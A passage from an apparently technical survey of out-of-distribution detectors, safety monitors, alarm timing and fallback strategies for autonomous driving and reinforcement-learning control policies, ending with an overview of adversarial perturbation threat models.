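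4. It computes the variance of the K scores for the chosen path, u(y) = Var_k[log q_k(y | x)]. A variance above a threshold is the alarm.

Filos and colleagues tested two cautious ways to combine the scores. One averages them, and the other uses only the lowest. The two rules can choose different paths, as in this example with three networks:

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst | Variance |
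|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | −6 | −2.67 | −6 | 5.56 |
| B | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

Averaging picks path A because two networks' high scores outweigh the third's low one, while the worst-case rule picks path B. The scores are logarithms, so the third network gives path A a density about 150 times lower than the other two do. If only the third network has learned something relevant about the scene, the worst-case rule avoids a crash that averaging would cause.

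The variance for path B is zero even though all three networks assign it a fairly low likelihood. Disagreement cannot reveal a mistake that every network makes, and networks trained on the same recordings may make many of the same mistakes. In Fail2Drive, for example, the four stronger models all scored 0 in the scenario with a wall across the road, although they differed in design and sensors.

### CARNOVEL

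To test the planner, Filos and colleagues created CARNOVEL, a set of CARLA routes with features absent from the training town. They trained every policy on Town01, then tested it on hills, roundabouts, a busy town and turns that are not right angles. Two of the rival methods had solved almost all of the standard CARLA challenge, which reuses training scenarios.

The table gives the share of runs that reached the destination without an infraction. All the policies learned by imitation.

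| Method | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional imitation learning | 65.7% | 60.0% | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Learning by cheating, camera | 0% | 50.0% | 8.0% | 20.0% |
| Learning by cheating, simulator data | 2.9% | 5.0% | 0% | 65.5% |
| Single imitative model | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% | 47.1% |
| Ensemble, best score | 68.6% | 75.0% | 6.0% | 50.9% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% | 64.5% |
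| Ensemble, worst score | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% | 62.7% |

The "best score" rule, which rates each path by the most favorable score any network gives it, also uses an ensemble, but it did little better than a single model overall and much worse on roundabouts. The improvement therefore seems to come from combining the scores cautiously rather than from extra networks alone. Neither averaging the scores nor taking the worst one is clearly better. On unusual turns, their gain over the single model is 10 to 13 percentage points, with standard errors of about 14 on the ensemble results, so it could be chance. The gains on hills and roundabouts are more convincing, but even the best rule failed on 58% of roundabout runs.

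Filos and colleagues also tried replacing the search for a path with a library of 64 stored paths, obtained by clustering the expert's driving. The library was 20 times faster and worked as well on familiar roads, but did noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. A library built from Town01 probably contains few paths that fit a roundabout.

The detection experiment used 50 scenes that led to a crash for each of two methods, with uncertainty recorded four seconds before impact. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning of a crash, but the single model's likelihood was not. This supports using disagreement among models rather than a single network's confidence. However, because every scene was chosen for ending in a crash, the experiment cannot measure how often the alarm would sound on an uneventful drive.

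The adaptive version of the planner requests a path from an expert whenever the variance exceeds the threshold. The car follows the expert's path, and the networks train on it. Unlike DAgger, this method does not require expert input in every state. The success rate rose with the number of expert demonstrations on the tasks where the original planner had done worst. The expert was CARLA's autopilot, which responds immediately, whereas a human driver would need time to take over. Filos and colleagues also acknowledge that the method needs many demonstrations and is prone to forgetting what it learned earlier.

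### Ensembles and dropout compared with image monitors

Training an ensemble takes several times as much compute as training one network. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar signal from a single network by running the same image through it repeatedly, with a different random few of its units switched off each time. If the steering output changes a lot from one pass to the next, the network is uncertain.

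*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared both methods with SelfOracle and with ThirdEye, which monitors maps of the image regions that influence the steering. The policy was DAVE-2, trained by imitation to keep its lane in the Udacity simulator. The recordings contained 265 failures, some in extreme weather or darkness, some in milder weather, and others in sunshine with networks that the experimenters had deliberately made faulty.

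The new monitors set their thresholds the same way SelfOracle does. The first two columns of numbers below are averages over all three kinds of failure and over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | Precision, extreme weather | Recall, faulty networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 37% | 92% | 22% | 95% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 42% | 92% |
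| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 100% | 93% |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 72% | 57% |
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 19% | 95% |

SelfOracle was weakest on the faulty networks, predicting only 57% of their failures, because they drove in sunshine and most of the images looked familiar. In extreme weather it predicted 95% of the failures, with better precision than the ensemble of five. Grewal and colleagues' conclusion that ensembles are better under all conditions therefore holds for the ensemble of 50 but not for the smaller ones.

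Grewal and colleagues trained new copies of DAVE-2 to score existing recordings of the failures, so the ensembles did not examine the faulty networks themselves. The disagreement before these failures probably arose because the car was drifting into positions that competent driving rarely reaches. An ensemble can apparently detect an unusual position on the road that SelfOracle's reconstruction error misses. The comparison probably somewhat overstates every monitor's performance, because each result uses the threshold that worked best on these same recordings.

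The ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image, and SelfOracle took 12.8. DAVE-2 is only about 4.7 megabytes, so a computer can run several copies at once. The ensemble would lose this speed advantage with a large policy such as Mallak and Maalouf's, which uses DINO features and was too slow for 30 frames a second even with a single copy.

### Predicting the next state

Image monitors and disagreement monitors can both miss clear ice, because the road may look familiar in the image and five policies may all choose the same wrong braking point. A dynamics detector can detect the ice because it checks how the car's state changes after each action. It learns the transition function from normal driving, predicts the next state from the current state and action, and raises an alarm when the prediction error grows.

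Suppose a car brakes fully at 15 metres per second. With a friction coefficient of 0.85, typical of dry asphalt, it loses about 0.83 metres per second in a tenth of a second, so a model trained on dry roads predicts a speed of 14.17. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, the car loses only about 0.10 and is travelling at 14.90. The prediction is wrong by 0.73 metres per second after a tenth of a second, whether or not the ice is visible.

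The error appears only when the car brakes, accelerates or turns, because a car cruising straight at constant speed moves almost identically on ice and on asphalt. The detector may therefore not detect ice until the car already needs more grip than the road provides. A monitor could brake lightly from time to time to test the road, but none of the detectors below does this.

### A driving test with a changed engine

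*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System* (Gardille and Ahmad, 2023) tested a dynamics detector on emergency braking in CARLA. The policy was trained with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Every tenth of a second, it receives the car's speed and the distance to an obstacle, which a separate network estimates from camera images, and brakes or accelerates. All training took place at midday in clear weather.

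One network predicts the next state, and D is the difference between the prediction and what happens. In normal driving, D should scatter around zero. The detector averages D over the last T steps and computes

τ = D̄ / (σ / √T),

where D̄ is the average and σ is the usual spread of the errors, which a second network estimates for the current situation. This is a Student's t-test of whether the errors have a bias. If the errors normally have a spread of 0.1 metres per second and a change in the car adds a bias of 0.03, τ is 0.95 after 10 steps and 2.12 after 50. Only the second value is large enough to reject chance at the usual 5% level. The test assumes that successive errors are independent, which errors a tenth of a second apart may not be.

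Gardille and Ahmad made two changes, each of which caused the policy to hit the obstacle on some runs. The dynamics detector had an AUROC of 0.82 when they raised the car's acceleration by 10%, and 0.93 when they changed the weather to hard rain at sunset. The rain made the camera network overestimate the distance to the obstacle, so its estimates no longer fitted the car's motion. A slippery road wasn't the cause, because CARLA's weather settings don't alter grip. A dynamics detector can therefore also detect some perception errors.

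The test became reliable only with more than 50 steps, or five seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres in that time. This may be fast enough to detect an altered engine early in a trip, but it is too slow to detect an icy patch just before a junction.

### Detectors tested on standard control tasks

Gardille and Ahmad's experiment is the only dynamics detector test discussed here that involves driving. The studies below use policies trained by RL on standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or landing a simulated spacecraft. In most of these tasks the detector receives exact positions and speeds, which are easier to predict than camera images.

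The usual baseline is the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which Nasvytis and colleagues treated as the state of the art in 2024. Several networks each predict a probability distribution over the next state, and the detector draws samples from each distribution. The anomaly score is the squared distance between the actual next state and the closest sample. Using the closest sample makes the detector tolerant of ordinary randomness, because a high score means no network produced a sample near the actual next state.

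PEDM also uses an ensemble, but it measures prediction error instead of disagreement. On ice, every network receives a familiar speed and braking command, so they should all make the same wrong prediction, which raises the prediction error but not the disagreement.

Checking one step at a time has a weakness of its own. Nasvytis and colleagues point out that dust on a camera lens produces a run of similar errors, each too small to stand out. They simulated this with noise that depends on its own past,

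Y_t = 0.95·Y_{t−1} + ε_t,

where ε_t is fresh random noise. They trained each policy with uncorrelated noise, then introduced the correlation partway through an episode. PEDM's average AUROC was 0.59 when the noise affected the observations and 0.57 when it affected the state itself, close to chance in both cases.

Their own detector, DEXTER, computes many statistics over the last ten steps, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values, and uses isolation forests to score how unusual they are. DEXTER beat the other detectors in 28 of the 30 settings that used pole balancing, a two-link pendulum or a robot arm. Another version adds up the scores over time, S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + A_t − Ā), where A_t is the current anomaly score and Ā is its normal average. This lets several slightly high scores in a row raise an alarm even when no single score would.

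PEDM was better than DEXTER at detecting large, sudden changes. On pole balancing, PEDM's AUROC was 0.90 to 1.00 for severe changes such as a strong external force, compared with 0.55 to 0.71 for DEXTER. For minor changes, DEXTER did better in four out of five cases. A car could therefore need both kinds of detector, for example one like PEDM to detect a burst tyre and one like DEXTER to detect a dirty lens.

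### A guarantee that nearly every normal step can satisfy

The conformal calibration used with image monitors bounds the rate of false alarms but not of missed outliers. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) instead aim to guarantee a detection rate in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*.

Their detector uses five conditional variational autoencoders. Each one compresses and rebuilds the next state, given the current state, so its reconstruction error should be large for a transition that was rare in training. To calibrate the detector, the engineer runs the policy in the training environment, pools the errors of all five networks and takes their δ-quantile as the threshold. The detector raises an alarm if all five errors for a new transition reach the threshold.

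Prashant and colleagues state that this guarantees a true positive rate of 1 − δ, assuming that the calibration set is large and representative of training. But the calibration errors come only from the training environment, so they don't show how large errors become when the dynamics change. A bound on missed detections needs another assumption, for instance that errors under changed dynamics tend to be at least as large as normal ones.

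Even with that assumption, the guarantee is of little use. If δ is 0.05, the threshold is so low that 95% of normal errors exceed it. Each network's error falls below the threshold on 5% of normal transitions on average, so at least one of the five errors does so on at most 25% of them. The remaining transitions, at least 75%, all raise false alarms. By the same reasoning, the detector is guaranteed to catch at least 75% of transitions under changed dynamics, and the 95% guarantee applies only to a detector with one network. An alarm that sounded at random on 75% of transitions would satisfy the same bound. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false positive rate, and they use several networks to reduce it.

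The detector's measured performance is more informative than its guarantee. The tests covered a lunar lander, a four-legged walker, a pendulum and pole balancing, with changes such as different gravity or random disturbances to the actions. The detector's AUROC on these changes was between 0.73 and 0.81, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for PEDM. It beat PEDM on all four tasks, but only narrowly on the walker. With an AUROC in this range, a detector set to catch most changes will also raise frequent false alarms.

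### The 2026 evaluations

The table gives results, averaged over nine faults, for four of the eight detectors in OOD-RL-Bench, the lunar-lander benchmark by Mittag and colleagues. An episode continues for 334 steps after the fault begins, and a detector that never raises an alarm is counted as taking all 334 steps to detect the fault.

| Detector | Average AUROC | False positives at 95% recall | Delay in steps |
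|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series statistics | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |

PEDM ranked first by AUROC but was the slowest of the eight methods to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score in a held-out set of normal transitions, and many faulty steps scored above typical normal steps without reaching it. When the fault multiplied the lander's movements by 2.2, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.93 and took 297 steps to raise an alarm, while time-series statistics had an AUROC of 0.90 and took 27 steps.

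Small changes in dynamics were much harder to detect. When the fault enlarged movements by only 15%, PEDM's AUROC fell to 0.61. Gardille and Ahmad obtained an AUROC of 0.82 for a 10% change in acceleration. Their detector pooled many steps instead of scoring each alone, which may explain the higher score, but the tasks also differ greatly.

Another ambiguity affects every dynamics detector. A large prediction error may mean that the environment has changed, or only that the moment is hard to predict, as when a lander's leg touches the ground. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a possible remedy. They trained a second model to work backwards, recovering the previous state from the next state and the action, and scored the contrast

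log q_f(s′ | s, a) − log q_r(s | s′, a),

where q_f is the forward model and q_r the reverse one. If a moment is hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty should cancel out. The detector then compares the contrast with its normal value at that step of an episode and averages the result over 20 steps.

Mittag and colleagues compared 15 detectors on six tasks: the lunar lander, a two-link pendulum, three simulated walking or running robots, and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. The new detector had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, ahead of PEDM's 0.917. But a control that used only the forward model, with the same calibration and averaging, scored 0.002 higher, a difference that was not statistically significant, and raised alarms about two steps sooner. The backward model added no measurable benefit, and they recommend the simpler version.

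Averaging over 20 steps instead of one raised the AUROC by 0.040, far more than any other component tested. Calibrating each step separately added 0.009, and including the action added 0.010. In an earlier pilot, including the action seemed to add 0.09, but that pilot used a single policy and compared scores from before and after a fault within the same episode, so it partly measured the ordinary drift of scores over time. When the researchers labelled the later part of normal episodes as faulty, 8 of the 15 detectors appeared to detect a fault. Earlier results that rely on comparisons within an episode may therefore be too high.

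PEDM also raised alarms after 12.5 steps on average in this study, compared with 272 in OOD-RL-Bench. The faults in the main comparison were generally easier to detect, and the threshold was the 95th percentile of normal scores instead of the maximum. With this lower threshold, about 5% of normal steps trigger a false alarm. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, that is one false alarm every two seconds on average.

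The figure of 0.958 is weak evidence that the detector would recognize ice. It covers only the four faults that the researchers could adjust reliably in all six tasks. Three of these corrupt the observations, and the fourth is a stuck actuator. The average excludes faults that scale the vehicle's movements, the closest equivalent to a loss of grip, because they met this standard in only three tasks. On the lunar lander, the new detector's AUROC for this type of fault was 0.805, barely above PEDM's 0.790. Calibrating by step also assumes that step 300 of one episode resembles step 300 of another, which is reasonable for a spacecraft that always starts above its landing pad but not for a car on an open road.

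## Whether an alarm comes early enough to prevent a crash

Benchmarks such as OOD-RL-Bench count detection delay in steps. On the road, the delay matters only relative to the time left before a crash. In that time, the detector's score has to cross its threshold, the software has to choose a response, a fallback has to take over, and the car has to slow down or turn enough within the limits of its tyres' grip. If any of these happens too late, the alarm may make the crash less severe but will not prevent it.

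### Half a second at 54 km/h

A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 15²/(2 × 6), or 18.75 metres, to stop. If an obstacle first becomes visible at 25 metres, the car can stop with 6.25 metres to spare, provided it brakes at once.

Suppose the detector raises an alarm only after several unfamiliar frames in a row, which takes half a second. The car travels another 7.5 metres before it brakes, so it needs 26.25 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 14 km/h. The longest delay that avoids a crash is 6.25/15, or about 0.42 seconds, including everything from the camera's exposure to the build-up of pressure in the brakes.

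Recent simulator studies use similar figures. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) counts a frontal collision as preventable only if the need to brake arises at least v/6 + 0.4 seconds before contact, where 6 is again the braking rate. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) assumes braking at 6.5 m/s² and adds a 1.5-metre margin, so the car needs 18.8 metres at this speed.

A car with less grip needs an earlier alarm to avoid a crash. With the friction coefficient of 0.5 that VehDyn uses for wet stone, the car needs about 22.9 metres to stop, and the alarm can be delayed by at most 0.14 seconds. Gardille and Ahmad's dynamics detector needed about five seconds of data, so it would be far too slow.

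Some unfamiliar conditions, such as fog, may build up minutes before anything blocks the road, so even a slow detector leaves time to reduce speed. At 10 metres per second, the same car on a dry road stops within 13.3 metres, including the half-second delay. Delay is most dangerous when the unfamiliar thing is the obstacle itself, such as a deer or an overturned lorry.

### Finding the last preventable moment

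In *Can you trust your Agent?* (2024), Haider, Roscher and colleagues measured whether alarms came in time to prevent harm. Their task was robot pick-and-place, not driving. An RL policy controlled a simulated seven-joint arm that lifted a box from a table and moved it to a target. Under training conditions, the arm succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes. The researchers then changed the environment in five ways and ran 100 episodes with each change. They counted an episode as critical if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

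The comparison covered three detectors: a nearest-neighbour method that measures how far each state lies from the training data, a recurrent network (LSTM) that predicts several steps ahead, and the dynamics ensemble PEDM. For a conventional score, every step in a changed environment counted as an outlier and every step in the original one as familiar. The average AUROC was 0.90 for both nearest neighbours and PEDM, and 0.89 for the LSTM.

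To learn which alarms could have helped, they found a deadline for each drop. They recreated the episode's starting conditions exactly, let the policy act until one step before the drop, and then switched to a fallback that stopped moving the arm. If the box still fell, they reran the episode and switched one step earlier, working back towards the start. The deadline was the step of the latest switch that prevented the drop.

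An alarm before the deadline counted as a detection, and a later alarm or no alarm counted as a miss. An alarm in an episode without a drop counted as a false positive. The researchers set each threshold at the 99th percentile of scores from the original environment.

| Change | Drops in 100 episodes | Preventable drops | Average deadline, steps before the drop | Timely alarms, nearest neighbour | LSTM | PEDM |
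|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large | 52 | 51 | 12.6 | 83% | 94% | 98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 30 | 30 | 18.9 | 10% | 13% | 43% |
| Sphere instead of box | 36 | 32 | 16.3 | 58% | 69% | 81% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 9.9 | 92% | 67% | 75% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 20.2 | 18% | 32% | 29% |

On average across the five changes, the three detectors gave timely alarms for 52%, 55% and 65% of drops, with false positive rates of 85%, 84% and 81% respectively.

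These results look much worse than an AUROC of 0.90, partly because AUROC doesn't measure whether an alarm comes in time. A high score after the box has fallen raises AUROC as much as one before it falls. With the sphere, the nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 0.97 but raised an alarm in time for only 58% of drops. Some changes also stay hidden until the robot touches the object. For example, a heavy box looks ordinary until the arm tries to lift it, and by then there may be little time left.

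The false positives arose mainly because unfamiliar conditions were often harmless. The heavy box stayed safe in 70 of 100 episodes, and an alarm in any of those counted as false even though the box was unfamiliar. A single alarm at any step was also enough to make a safe episode a false positive. At a false alarm rate of 1% per step, an episode of 50 steps would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the steps were independent. The rates of 81–85% come from changed environments, so they do not measure how often the alarm would sound in normal operation.

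The detection rates probably slightly understate the detectors' performance. They match whole numbers of episodes only if the denominator includes every drop, including those that no alarm could have prevented. Counting only preventable drops would raise the three averages to about 61%, 68% and 78%. With the moving box, the main limit was the fallback of freezing the arm, which could prevent only 27 of 68 drops. A better fallback would have changed the alarm deadlines and every detector's score.

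### Timely alarms in simulated traffic

In *Dual Stress*, Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with a simulated small-scale car in crossing traffic. The car has no learned policy. Its controller plans about a second ahead by solving an optimisation problem with constraints on the car's distance from other vehicles. The monitor measures how much these constraints worsen the controller's solution and raises an alarm when this effect suddenly increases. It therefore detects hazards, whether or not they are unfamiliar.

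Of 2,000 scenarios, 309 ended in a collision that braking could still have prevented after the scenario began. An alarm counted as timely if it came at least 0.1 seconds before the last moment at which braking would work. The monitor gave timely warning of 69% of these collisions, compared with 47% for a set of 15 conventional detectors based on measures such as predicted distance and time to collision. In 78 collisions, neither warned in time, though an alarm always sounded, typically only 0.05 seconds too late.

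The researchers then replayed the 85 collisions that only their monitor had caught in time, with the car braking fully from the moment of the alarm. The car avoided 82 of them, so the alarms were usually early enough. Because the researchers did not test braking at other moments, the replay does not show how much the alarms' exact timing mattered.

Delaying every sensor measurement by 50 milliseconds raised the number of preventable collisions from 309 to 578, and a 100-millisecond delay raised it to 969. The car's nominal speed was only 3 metres per second, so it moved about 30 centimetres during the longer delay.

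A generous definition of "in time" can make a monitor seem more effective than it is. *GuardAD* (2026) compared a human driver with DriveLM, a vision-language driving model, in a CARLA scene where a pedestrian runs into the lane. Over 20 trials each, the collision rate was 35% for the human, 65% for DriveLM and 40% for DriveLM with a safety guard. But *GuardAD* scored both model conditions offline, and counted a collision as avoided if a stop command came within the 2.5 seconds before it.

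A car travelling at 15 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² must start braking at least 1.25 seconds before it would otherwise reach the pedestrian, so an alarm in the later half of that window would come too late. The drop from 13 collisions to 8 is also small enough to be due to chance.

### Two networks on one small computer

Part of the delay comes from computation, and adding a detector can slow down the system it protects. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, studied this with camera images from drives by the CARLA simulator's autopilot. The system braked if YOLO, an object detection network trained on labelled images, found a vehicle or pedestrian, or if the OOD detector flagged the image. Both YOLO and the OOD detector were trained on images with little or no artificial rain, and images with heavier rain served as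 the outliers.

Their risk model adds up the probability of each kind of failure times its severity:

R = 3 × P(no braking when there is an obstacle) + 1 × P(braking when there is none).

A missed obstacle has a severity of 3 because it can lead to a head-on collision, and needless braking has a severity of 1 because another vehicle may hit the car from behind. Risk is the sum of each event's probability times its severity. If an OOD detector cuts the probability of a missed obstacle from 0.20 to 0.05 but raises the probability of needless braking from 0.02 to 0.06, the risk falls from 0.62 to 0.21.

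Both networks ran on the graphics processor of a Jetson Nano, a small embedded computer, one after the other. If a network did not finish within 250 milliseconds, its work was discarded and the car did not act on it. Larger images helped YOLO find objects but made it miss more deadlines, and time spent running the OOD detector left less for YOLO. Yuhas and Easwaran therefore searched for the combination of image sizes, detector type and thresholds that minimised risk without using more of the processor than YOLO had used alone.

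The best combination reduced YOLO's images from 192 to 160 pixels on each side and gave the OOD detector images of 64 pixels. Risk fell by about two-thirds, from 0.634 to 0.210, while processor use stayed almost the same, at about 92%. The paper gives the reduction as 42.3%, which is the difference between the two scores, not a percentage of the original risk.

The best OOD detector used only the encoder of a variational autoencoder. A detector that also reconstructed the image missed too many deadlines. No combination was feasible on this computer with a deadline of 200 milliseconds. Extending the deadline to 333 milliseconds did not help either, giving a risk of 0.274.

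Even 250 milliseconds is slow for the car in the stopping-distance example. If an obstacle appears just after one image is taken, a quarter of a second may pass before the next image and another quarter before the result. The total delay is then half a second, the same delay that caused the crash in that example.

The fall in risk is also calculated from labelled images, not from a count of crashes avoided. The calculation treats successive frames as independent, although rain persists from one frame to the next. Most of the remaining risk comes from needless braking, so the result depends heavily on the choice to give needless braking a severity of only 1.

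### Choosing a fallback

Braking is the simplest fallback. *AutoAgent0* compared it with more active recovery manoeuvres, such as reversing or passing the obstacle, when no path passed its rule-based check. The tests used the Fail2Drive routes in CARLA and SparseDriveV2, a planner trained mainly on demonstrations of ordinary driving.

| System | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
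| Driving policy alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| Path check and braking | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| Path check, improved perception and braking | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| Path check, improved perception and recovery manoeuvres | 0.145 | 83.4% |

Braking prevented most collisions but could leave the car stuck behind an obstacle. With recovery manoeuvres, the car completed more routes but had almost three times as many collisions as with braking and the same perception. The simulator paused while a vision-language model chose the manoeuvre, which typically took about 4.2 seconds. A real car at 15 metres per second would travel 63 metres in that time, so it would have to brake before planning a recovery manoeuvre.

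Slowing down keeps the car moving, but the software has to slow it at the right moments. On 160 of the routes, a monitor slowed the car when the policy's scores for its candidate paths were uncertain, which reduced the success rate from 63.8% to 46.3%. In one scene, the warning did not last the three updates needed to trigger a response, and the car hit a pedestrian.

The same comparison included an adapted version of AESOP, in which an anomaly alarm prompts a language model to choose between driving on and heading for a place to stop. Of these driving tests, this one comes closest to testing an OOD detector with a working fallback. Success fell to 48.8%, possibly because the system intervened too often. The comparison used one run per route. It also gave no separate collision counts, so some of the additional failures may have been safe stops.

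Handing control to a person takes more time. In *REDOUBT*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues list manual takeover as a possible response when the traffic scene is unfamiliar or the planned path is uncertain. They argue that checking for these conditions might have prevented crashes like that of the Xiaomi SU7 in March 2025, which killed three people. But if a driver needs three seconds to look up and take over, a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 45 metres in that time, so handover is better suited to gathering fog than to an obstacle 25 metres away.

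Another option is to switch to a different controller. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* added a conventional planner as a fallback for TransFuser++, a policy trained by imitation. A separate module estimated the risk of each planned path from nearby vehicles, lane markings and right-of-way rules, and the conventional planner took over if the risk was too high.

In 160 CARLA scenarios where another vehicle ran a red light, a fallback planner reduced collisions with that vehicle from 48 to 5. However, the planner sometimes swerved more sharply than the car could follow, which caused seven new collisions with trees or fences, all at one junction. TFv6, a newer network without the fallback, had eight vehicle collisions and hit nothing at the roadside. The system with the fallback ran slower than real time and received some perfect information from the simulator.

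*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) backs up the learned system with a conventional lidar algorithm that engineers can verify. The algorithm checks for obstacles that the learned system has missed. It provably detects any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and algorithm. This bound sets a maximum safe speed.

An earlier version of the system was overly cautious because it could only override the learned planner with a full stop. The new version, in effect a shield, sends the violated safety limit back to the planner, which tries again. The backup takes over only if the new plan also fails.

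The proof that every chosen action is safe assumes that the check never passes an unsafe action, that the car starts in a state from which the backup can always keep it safe, and that the backup operates within its stated limits. Heavy rain could put the lidar outside those limits, so even a verified backup may need a monitor for unfamiliar conditions.

A fallback that only passes a warning to the driving policy is riskier. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) examined driving models that reason about a scene before acting, and found that they can perceive a hazard without responding to it. In CARLA scenes with a hazard, the planned path ran into it 58% of the time at familiar sites and 65% at new ones. The failure was worse in a closed-loop test, where the model could replan as it approached a stationary vehicle.

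### When stopping is dangerous

A car that stops in a motorway lane or on a level crossing may be in more danger than one that keeps moving slowly. On ice, hard braking can take away the grip needed for steering. The fallback should therefore depend on the place and the fault, so some sensors and controls must still work after the alarm. For example, a camera blinded by glare cannot guide the car to the hard shoulder.

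Log replay can exaggerate the danger of stopping, because other vehicles follow their recorded paths and cannot brake for a stopped car. *AETHER* (2026) ran four driving planners through the same scenes with replayed traffic and with traffic that could react. In replay, the tested car was in 200 collisions with other vehicles where it was not at fault, and 98% of these were rear-end collisions. Letting the traffic react lowered not-at-fault collisions by 0.28 per run.

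Only 6% of the 200 collisions came just after the tested car braked hard, so sudden stops were not the main cause. Even so, replayed traffic, which does not react to the car, would make a stopping fallback look more dangerous than it is. Reactive traffic could make it look safer than it is if simulated drivers respond more reliably than people do.

### What a safety argument must show

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a software error. A driving policy can cause a crash even when every part works as designed, and ISO 21448, often called SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers this kind of harm. According to Haider and colleagues, ISO 21448 calls for evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from conditions that nobody considered during design, and for continued checks after release.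 It gives little guidance on acceptance criteria for particular machine learning methods.

Haider and colleagues propose that developers of an OOD detector define the intended operating conditions, work out how unknown conditions could arise, and then justify the detector, its threshold and its fallback. A high AUROC supports only part of this justification. Developers also need evidence that the detector responds to the relevant unknowns and that the alarm and fallback together reduce harm.

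The intended operating conditions differ from the training distribution. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a rare traffic sign that belongs to the intended conditions but appears in too few training images for the model to learn it. A model may also fail to learn a sign because of how engineers configured its training. A detector that measures distance from the training data could flag the rare sign but might miss the second kind of failure, because the input resembles the training data.

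Even in ordinary driving, the evidence that alarms correspond to danger can be weak. Advani and colleagues measured how unusual VAD's internal image and map features were. The resulting scores predicted plans that were poor or led to collisions about as well as guessing, with AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.53.

Prevented crashes must also be weighed against needless interventions. Suppose unfamiliar conditions would cause a crash on 1 in 10,000 trips. If the alarm comes in time in 65% of those cases and the fallback then works 90% of the time, the system prevents 58.5% of the crashes, or 0.585 per 10,000 trips. If false alarms also stop the car on 1% of trips, there are 100 needless stops per 10,000 trips. The system does more harm than good if more than about 0.6% of those stops cause an equally severe crash.

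Estimating such small probabilities takes far more driving than most experiments include. *Check Your Blind Spots* compared several perception systems over 465 simulated runs each and found between two and eight preventable collisions per system. According to the paper, the experiment measures braking behaviour, not driving safety.

Conditions change after release, so a safety argument that was sound at launch can become outdated. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend that the vehicle keep checking whether it meets its safety requirements and log every violation. Developers should decide in advance what the vehicle does immediately after each alert, how they will assess its effect, and how they will correct the cause.

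## Adversarial changes to sensor input

The crash probabilities in a safety argument hold only if nobody chooses the conditions to cause a crash. An adversary looks for the change that does the most harm, so an input that would almost never occur by chance can still matter.

A weather test estimates how often a policy fails over ordinary variations, while a worst-case test checks whether any variation within a limit makes it fail. If a policy brakes correctly on 999 of 1,000 slightly altered versions of an image, its average score is 99.9%, but its worst-case score on that image is zero because an adversary would choose the one version where it fails.

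### The perturbed observation

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, define the setting for safe RL. The car is in state s, but the adversary replaces the observation with s̃, and the policy chooses its action from s̃. The road, the traffic and the car's real speed stay the same. The adversary must keep the false observation close to the true one:

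‖s̃ − s‖ ≤ ε.

Researchers often measure the size of an adversarial change by the most it alters any single number in the input, and they call the maximum allowed size ε. If ε is 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the adversary may brighten or darken each pixel by up to 8 levels.

Small changes to many pixels can have a large effect because the adversary makes them all push the network's output in the same direction. Suppose a network's steering depends equally on 10,000 pixels. If each pixel becomes 8 levels brighter or darker at random, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about 100 times the effect of one pixel. If the adversary chooses whether to brighten or darken each pixel, the effects add up to 10,000 times the effect of one.

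Adversarial training exposes the policy to such changes while it learns. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, write the goal as

min over π, max over δ in Δ: J(π, δ),

where J is the expected cost of policy π when the adversary makes change δ, and Δ is the set of permitted changes. The choice of Δ matters. If it is extremely large, the policy has to cope with every conceivable environment at once and ends up choosing its actions at random.

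### What each attack assumes about access

A threat model defines what an adversary can change, how much they can change it, and what they know about the system. The adversary knows the network's weights in a white-box model but not in a black-box model, where they may prepare the changes on a substitute network instead.

Small digital perturbations alter the data after the sensor records it, so the adversary needs access to it inside the car. They are easy to apply in a simulator, so they are useful for finding weaknesses, but they are a poor guide to how likely an attack is.

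A physical attack puts an object in the scene, such as a printed patch on a road sign. The adversary needs no access to the car, but the object has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes such attacks as costly to deploy and sensitive to environmental conditions.

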